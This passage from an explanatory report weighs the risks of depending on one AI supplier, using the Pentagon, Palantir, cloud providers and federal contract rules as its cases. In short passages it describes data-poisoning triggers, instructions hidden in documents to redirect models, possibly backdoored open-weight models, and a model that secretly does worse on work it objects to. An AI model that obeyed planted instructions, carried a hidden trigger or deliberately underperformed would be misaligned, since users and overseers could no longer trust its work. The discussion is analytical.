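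In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan, who also co-wrote the 2021 proof, think the danger is smaller than critics suppose. They point out that if there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. They accept that varied algorithms make better use of information when each is equally good, but a single system that combines them all could do at least as well. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in one hiring model and concludes that the risk to overall welfare doesn't seem grave.

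The argument about jobs doesn't apply to every decision, because it depends on the number of jobs being fixed. The number of wrongly denied insurance claims can vary, and so can the number of civilian buildings on a target list.

### Attacks that work on several models

An attacker can exploit what models have in common, for example by planting harmful text in the data they learn from, which is called poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that as few as 250 planted documents made models produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger appeared. About the same number worked on every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger ones had learned from up to 20 times as much clean text.

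Providers take much of their training text from the same public websites, so one set of planted documents could reach several of them. The experiment doesn't show that this would work on a frontier model, which is much larger and goes through more filtering and later training. Gibberish is also easy to notice. A hidden tendency to leave out certain facts would be more dangerous and probably harder to plant.

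Other attacks target a model already in use. An attacker might hide instructions in a document, hoping a model will follow them instead of the user's. If an agency gives that document to two models, both read the hidden instructions, and the attacker can practise beforehand on an open-weight model. An attack that works on one model may fail on another, so a second model still makes the attacker's job harder. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that even a mixed group of models remains exposed to attacks that transfer between them and to poisoned shared data.

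Some shared failures come from the data rather than the models. If a database still lists a school as a naval building, as one did at Minab, a second model that reads the same entry will probably repeat the mistake.

### Palantir, the clouds and Nvidia

Federal News Network's *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026), a commentary on the May agreements, describes a system in which different companies supply different layers, such as models, chips and large-scale deployment. This limits how much any one company controls, but there is no backup for a layer that only one company supplies.

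In Maven, all the models reach their users through Palantir. Suppose two models are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, independently, and the software that connects them to users is unavailable 0.1% of the time:

Both models down: 0.5% × 0.5% × 8,760 hours ≈ 13 minutes a year

Connecting software down: 0.1% × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.8 hours a year

Adding a third model would save at most those 13 minutes. To reduce the 8.8 hours, the Pentagon would need a second way to reach the models.

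The Pentagon is instead relying more on Palantir. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) describes a memo that orders agencies to find uses for the company's software but doesn't mention the justifications the law requires for buying without competition. The Pentagon took seven months to replace the model inside Maven. Replacing Maven itself, which nobody has tried, would mean moving more than 100,000 users, along with their data connections and working routines.

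Cloud computing offers more choice, but customers can easily miss that two of their models depend on the same cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run much of the world's rented computing, and all three sell Claude. A company that buys Claude through Amazon and runs an open-weight model on Amazon's servers depends on Amazon for both. Buying the same Claude model through both Amazon and Google would protect the company better against an outage, but not against Claude's errors or a dispute with Anthropic.

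Reliance on Nvidia creates a slower risk. Chips already in a data center keep working if Nvidia has a bad year or a government blocks its exports, so the models wouldn't all stop at once. But a shortage could delay new capacity for several providers together, raising prices and tightening usage limits. Google's own chips, which also run some of Anthropic's work, are a partial alternative, but Google and Nvidia both depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their most advanced chips.

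*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces these dependencies to a decades-long shift toward relying on private companies for weapons and military technology. If they are right, replacing Anthropic with OpenAI mainly changes which company has influence over the military and has less effect on how much influence such companies have.

### The case for fewer suppliers

Every extra supplier is another way for secrets to leak. A backup keeps a service running because all the providers would have to fail before the work stopped, but a leak at any one of them is enough to expose the data. If each provider has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, independently of the others, four providers holding the same data have a combined chance of:

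1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

Isolated copies on a classified network reduce this danger but don't remove it, because each new model still brings new software and more people who need access.

Testing several models also takes more staff time. A team with 12 months of staff time can spend all of it on one model or three months on each of four. With the full 12 months on one model, the team can look for rare failures, learn how it tends to behave and repeat the tests after each update. Hedden and Raghavan similarly suggest that hiring discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined results of many. Using several suppliers also makes integration harder, according to the Federal News Network commentary, which favours the approach.

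However, more thorough testing can't prevent a dispute over terms, and an excellent record doesn't help customers when their only service is down. A single supplier also has less reason to cooperate with testers if it knows the customer can't leave.

The better choice therefore depends on which failure would do the most damage. An office that handles very sensitive files and can wait a day for its summaries may be safer with one thoroughly tested model. A command that plans strikes around the clock has a stronger reason to keep a second model ready. The second model would probably protect it well against an outage or a dispute with a provider, but much less well against a mistake about what is inside a building.

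## How can agencies and companies reduce their dependence?

An organisation that wants a backup model has to do most of the setup before it needs one. In May 2026 Under Secretary Emil Michael said the Pentagon had no quick alternative to Claude because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) reports his promise that the Pentagon would "never again" depend on a single model. Better software and testing can make a switch faster, while contracts and regulation mostly give the customer more warning.

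### Software that switches between models

A program written for one provider's model usually sends requests in that provider's format. A router is software that sits between the program and several models. An insurer's claims program, for example, could send every request to the router in one common format. The router would choose a model by a rule, such as sending photographs to Gemini and letters to Claude, and translate the request for that model. If Claude returned an error or took longer than 20 seconds, the router would send the letter to ChatGPT instead.

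Routing works well against short outages. It also helps when a provider raises its prices, because the insurer can move its letters to another provider by changing one rule. But the Pentagon's testers found that prompts need adjusting for each model, so with 40 prompts and three models, the insurer would have to test and maintain 120 versions. The router can also fail, and if the insurer buys it from another company, it depends on one more supplier.

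Maven's users can already choose and switch models, and Stan reported that Palantir's Shyam Sankar credits this ability with driving the company's commercial growth. Palantir therefore has a good reason to keep the models replaceable, but no such reason to make its own software replaceable.

The Pentagon is asking cloud companies to make their systems connect more easily, Rand Waldron of Oracle told Defense One's sister publication Nextgov/FCW. He expects it to use different models for writing code, analysing data, managing supplies and targeting, and said officials wanted to replace Anthropic with "four model providers". Each team might get a better model this way, but none would have a backup. If the Pentagon had a 5% chance of losing each provider in a given year, independently of the others, its chance of losing at least one would be:

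1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

If an agency or company split its teams among several AI providers, losing one would stop less work than losing a sole provider, but losses would happen more often. To avoid interruptions, each team would need a second model that could do its particular job.

### Testing models on the customer's own work

To choose that second model, a customer needs tasks with known answers. The insurer could run 100 old claims through two models and compare the results with the correct decisions. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo to federal agencies, similarly requires them to use their own data for independent evaluations, and requires vendors to give them enough access and time. The memo adds that the test data should resemble the real work and be inaccessible to the vendor. Otherwise the vendor could prepare its model for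 the test.

Small tests can easily mislead. Suppose the first model gets 90 of the 100 claims right and the second gets 86. They differ on 16 claims, with the first model right on ten and the second on six. If you tossed a coin 16 times, you would get a split at least that uneven nearly half the time, so the insurer has learned little about which model is better. If the proportions were the same over 1,000 claims, the split would be 100 to 60, which would be strong evidence that the first model is better.

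A computer can mark a model's decisions to approve or reject claims almost for free, but people have to judge its letters and reports. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each letter, marking 1,000 letters from each of two models takes 500 hours, or about three months of one person's time. The insurer would have to repeat at least part of this whenever a provider replaced its model. A sensible compromise would be to run the automatic tests after every update and use human reviewers only for major versions.

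The OMB memo doesn't apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems, but Congress has ordered some testing there. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI. Intelligence agencies must track how well the AI they buy performs. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* reported that the act also provides for testing standards for publicly available models on classified systems. These duties are binding, but they don't require agencies to keep the second-best model installed.

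### How much is a backup worth?

Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of losing its provider. Without the model it loses $2 million a month, and it needs six months to switch. Its expected loss is:

5% × $2 million × 6 months = $600,000 a year

A tested backup that cuts the delay to one month reduces this to:

5% × $2 million × 1 month = $100,000 a year

The backup saves $500,000 a year on average, so it is worth paying up to that much for it. This figure depends heavily on the assumed 5% chance of losing the provider in a given year, and nobody has good data on how often companies lose one. At 1% the backup would be worth $100,000 a year, and at 20%, $2 million.

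Ordinary outages add little to these figures. A loss of $2 million a month is about $2,700 an hour, so 20 hours of outages a year would cost around $55,000. A company worried only about outages should therefore look for a cheap backup, such as a router with a second account, and let its more complicated work wait.

An idle backup uses hardly any tokens, so most of its cost is staff time. The bank in the earlier example needed 800 working days to adapt its 400 automated tasks to a new model. At $800 a day, that would cost $640,000, more than the backup saves in its first year. But if 50 of the tasks account for 80% of the potential loss, adapting only those would cost $80,000 and save up to $400,000 a year.

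The saving also depends on the backup model working. If a company has never tried the backup on real work and the switch has only an even chance of succeeding, the expected saving falls from $500,000 to $250,000. A company could test the backup by sending it perhaps one in 20 everyday requests all year. Staff would then notice a broken prompt or an expired password before an emergency.

The average loss is the wrong guide for some organisations. Six months without the model would cost the company in the example $12 million. If it had only $5 million in the bank, it might reasonably pay more than its average loss of $500,000 a year to avoid going out of business, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fires on average. The formula is even less useful to a military command, because some of the command's losses would be lives.

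### Running an open-weight model in-house

Holding a copy of an open-weight model is the strongest technical protection against losing a provider, because the customer can keep using the model if its developer goes bankrupt, retires it or objects to the customer's work. Michael said in May that the Pentagon was adopting open-source models (Jain, 2026, *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*). Sankar said Nvidia's Nemotron has since taken over some of Claude's work, but he didn't say how much.

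In June, Palantir announced a system for running customised versions of Nvidia's Nemotron models on networks isolated from the internet. Agencies can train the models on their own data, keep the resulting weights and continue improving them, according to Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*. Nvidia describes the customised models as "frontier-quality", but its announcement gives no test scores, and the company sells the chips that the models run on. The arrangement also shifts some of the dependence to Palantir, whose software would control which data the model could use. An agency that left Palantir would keep its model but have to rebuild those data controls.

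The main drawback of open-weight models is their lower quality. In late 2026 the best ones come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the leading closed models. For many tasks that gap is tolerable. The copy of Claude in Maven may have been just as out of date, so an open-weight model that the Pentagon can install quickly might be no worse than a leading model that takes months to approve. The gap matters more for difficult work such as long coding tasks, which a slightly weaker model may fail to finish.

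Chinese models are a practical option for many companies, but a difficult one for the Pentagon. A model on an isolated computer can't send its prompts to Beijing, but its developer could have trained it to behave badly in rare circumstances, such as writing insecure code when a prompt mentions a certain weapon. Nobody can rule this out by inspecting the weights. The risk is much less serious for an insurer that uses the model to sort letters than for a military planner.

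Federal buying rules also favour American models. A new GSA contract clause directs contractors to use, as much as possible, systems that Americans develop and operate. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause relaxes some of its terms on foreign control for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Models with only their weights published don't qualify. The exception makes some sense because outsiders can look for planted text in published training data, though there may be far too much of it to check thoroughly.

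Cost is the other obstacle. Suppose the insurer pays a provider $300,000 a year for Claude. Running an open-weight model might cost $400,000 a year for servers and the same for two engineers. The insurer would save money only if its usage grew to more than two and a half times the current level and the same servers could handle the extra work. A smaller firm could run the model on a rented server, which is cheaper but leaves it dependent on a cloud company.

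### Training on classified data

The Pentagon has discussed letting AI companies train models on secret reports in a secure data center, after testing the models with unclassified data such as satellite images, according to MIT Technology Review. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, reported that the aim is more accurate information. Training on thousands of reports changes a model's weights, which doesn't happen when the model reads a report in a prompt. The model could then learn what an obscure abbreviation means, how a particular unit writes its reports or what a certain type of launcher looks like from above, and apply this to reports it has never seen.

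Training creates a new way for secrets to leak inside the government. A search program can check an analyst's clearance before it opens a file, but a model trained on that file might repeat its contents to anyone who uses the model. An employee could learn the names of service members without having permission to see them. A leak to the public is less likely because the systems have no internet connection. The Pentagon could limit the problem by training separate models for people with different clearances, though this would require more of its scarce secure computing power.

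Training would probably also tie the Pentagon more closely to the companies that do it. Suppose training raises the first provider's model from 80% to 88% on a test of identifying military units. Six months later, a rival releases a model that scores 84% without secret training. If the Pentagon were comparing only the ordinary versions, at 80% and 84%, it would switch. But the first provider's trained model still looks better, although the rival's might reach 92% with the same training. To find out, the Pentagon would have to bring the rival into the secure data center and repeat the training.

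The companies would also learn more about military work. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes the original report's warning that the plan would bring AI firms into closer contact with classified data. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearances to see it. Owning the data is a safeguard because the Pentagon could use it to train a competitor's model. But the Pentagon can do little with the weights of a customised closed model unless it has the right to run that model, so its contract should settle what happens to the customised model when the relationship ends.

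The Pentagon could avoid much of this by training an open-weight model itself. It would start with a weaker model and need its own engineers, but no provider could end its access by refusing to renew a contract. Training might more than make up for the open model's lower accuracy, so this seems worth testing on a narrow task before the Pentagon commits its best data to closed models.

### What federal contracts now require

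OMB's memo binds the civilian agencies it covers and applies to contracts solicited on or after September 30, 2025, and to renewals of older contracts. Agencies must include terms that reduce lock-in, such as data and model portability, agency rights to code written under the contract, and clear pricing. The memo is weaker on product changes, since agencies need only consider asking for notice of new features.

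A year after the memo began applying to new contracts, the Department of Health and Human Services declared that only Claude could meet its needs. A portability clause lets an agency take its files elsewhere, but doesn't require it to test another chatbot before it needs one. The memo also would not have covered Claude on the classified networks, where the government's dependence was greatest.

GSA's clause contains more specific protections. Since October 19, 2026, it has applied to new GSA solicitations for language model systems that handle government data, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* explains that the clause binds a contractor once it is in the contract and overrides the contractor's own commercial terms. GSA adopted the clause as a departure from its normal regulations, so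 the agency could still withdraw or change it during formal rulemaking.

Contractors must give 30 days' written notice before they add or replace a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). Agencies have less protection when a provider retires a model that another company sells to the government. The seller must pass on the provider's notice within five business days, but only has to make its best efforts to offer the successor. The March draft of the clause had required access to both the old and the new model for 30 days for major versions and 15 days for minor ones, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The June draft also provided for a period of overlap, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026).

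The change is understandable, because a seller can't keep a model running after its developer switches it off. But the agency's protection now depends on how much notice the developer gives. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice before it retired GPT-4.5, which would leave an agency about 12 weeks even if the seller took all five days to pass the notice on. Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days. With that little notice, an agency could lose the model before the seller told it.

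Contractors also have seven days to report any change that makes a model's answers materially worse or weakens its safeguards. This should help with faults that somebody detects, but it would have done little in the first weeks of Anthropic's 2025 bugs, which the company's own tests missed.

When an agency leaves, the contractor must help it export its data in open or standard formats. The contractor must then delete the government's data and anything it custom-built for the government, including specially trained model weights, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects secrets, but an agency that forgets to ask for a copy could lose a model it spent a year improving.

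Strict terms can also deter suppliers that agencies need. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many of the changes but said parts of the clause could still hamper companies that want to sell to the government, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*. If small providers decide the paperwork isn't worth it, a rule against lock-in could leave agencies with fewer alternatives.

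Two bills in Congress would cover more of the Pentagon's work. The Senate bill on incident reports, from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to report suspected incidents that affect a model's availability as well as its security, and certify every 90 days that their information is still accurate, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 contracts would meet the threshold if "worth" means a contract's ceiling, but not if it means the sum the Pentagon first committed. A House bill would require competition for large cloud and model contracts, according to Congress Docket's *To provide for certain requirements relating to cloud, data infrastructure*.

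### The audits promised by December 31

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour such as hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that an internal team and an outside auditor would check these controls, and that an independent committee of each company's board would oversee the work. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies have until December 31 to hire the auditors and until January 31, 2027, to put minimum internal standards in place.

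The accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would break no law, although President Trump called it morally binding. The signers also haven't agreed on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. One auditor might spend six months attacking a model while another spends a week reading the company's policies, and both could report that the controls work.

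A thorough audit might find that a model secretly does worse on work it objects to, which few customers could discover for themselves, but it wouldn't stop a provider from raising prices, retiring a model or quarrelling with the Pentagon. Many customers also get access to models through Palantir, Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the accord. The audits would be more useful to customers if purchase contracts required the provider to share the results.

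### How bank regulators handle critical suppliers

Financial regulators have gone further, because a failure at one technology company could stop payments at many banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has been binding on banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. If a firm uses an outside technology service for a critical function, it must have a documented exit plan and test it. The contract must also require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period while the firm moves elsewhere. A European insurer that relied on Claude to settle claims would almost certainly have to meet these requirements.

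A guaranteed transition period would have helped Windsurf's users, and GSA's clause does not provide one when a provider retires a model. A transition period is less useful if the government orders the shutdown, as it did with Anthropic's two top models in June, though a tested exit plan would still have helped.

The EU law also lets European authorities supervise the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named the first 19. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities can inspect these companies and make recommendations. If a supplier refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, the authorities can charge it a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, that would be about $2.7 million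 a day, or roughly $500 million over six months.

Britain has similar rules for suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of its financial system. The rules took effect in January 2025 and require these suppliers to test their services and report serious incidents, but they apply only to companies that the Treasury has designated. The Treasury had designated none by January 2026, when a parliamentary committee urged it to act on major AI and cloud providers. Older rules already required British banks to plan for leaving their important outside suppliers, so the new rules mainly add duties for the suppliers themselves.
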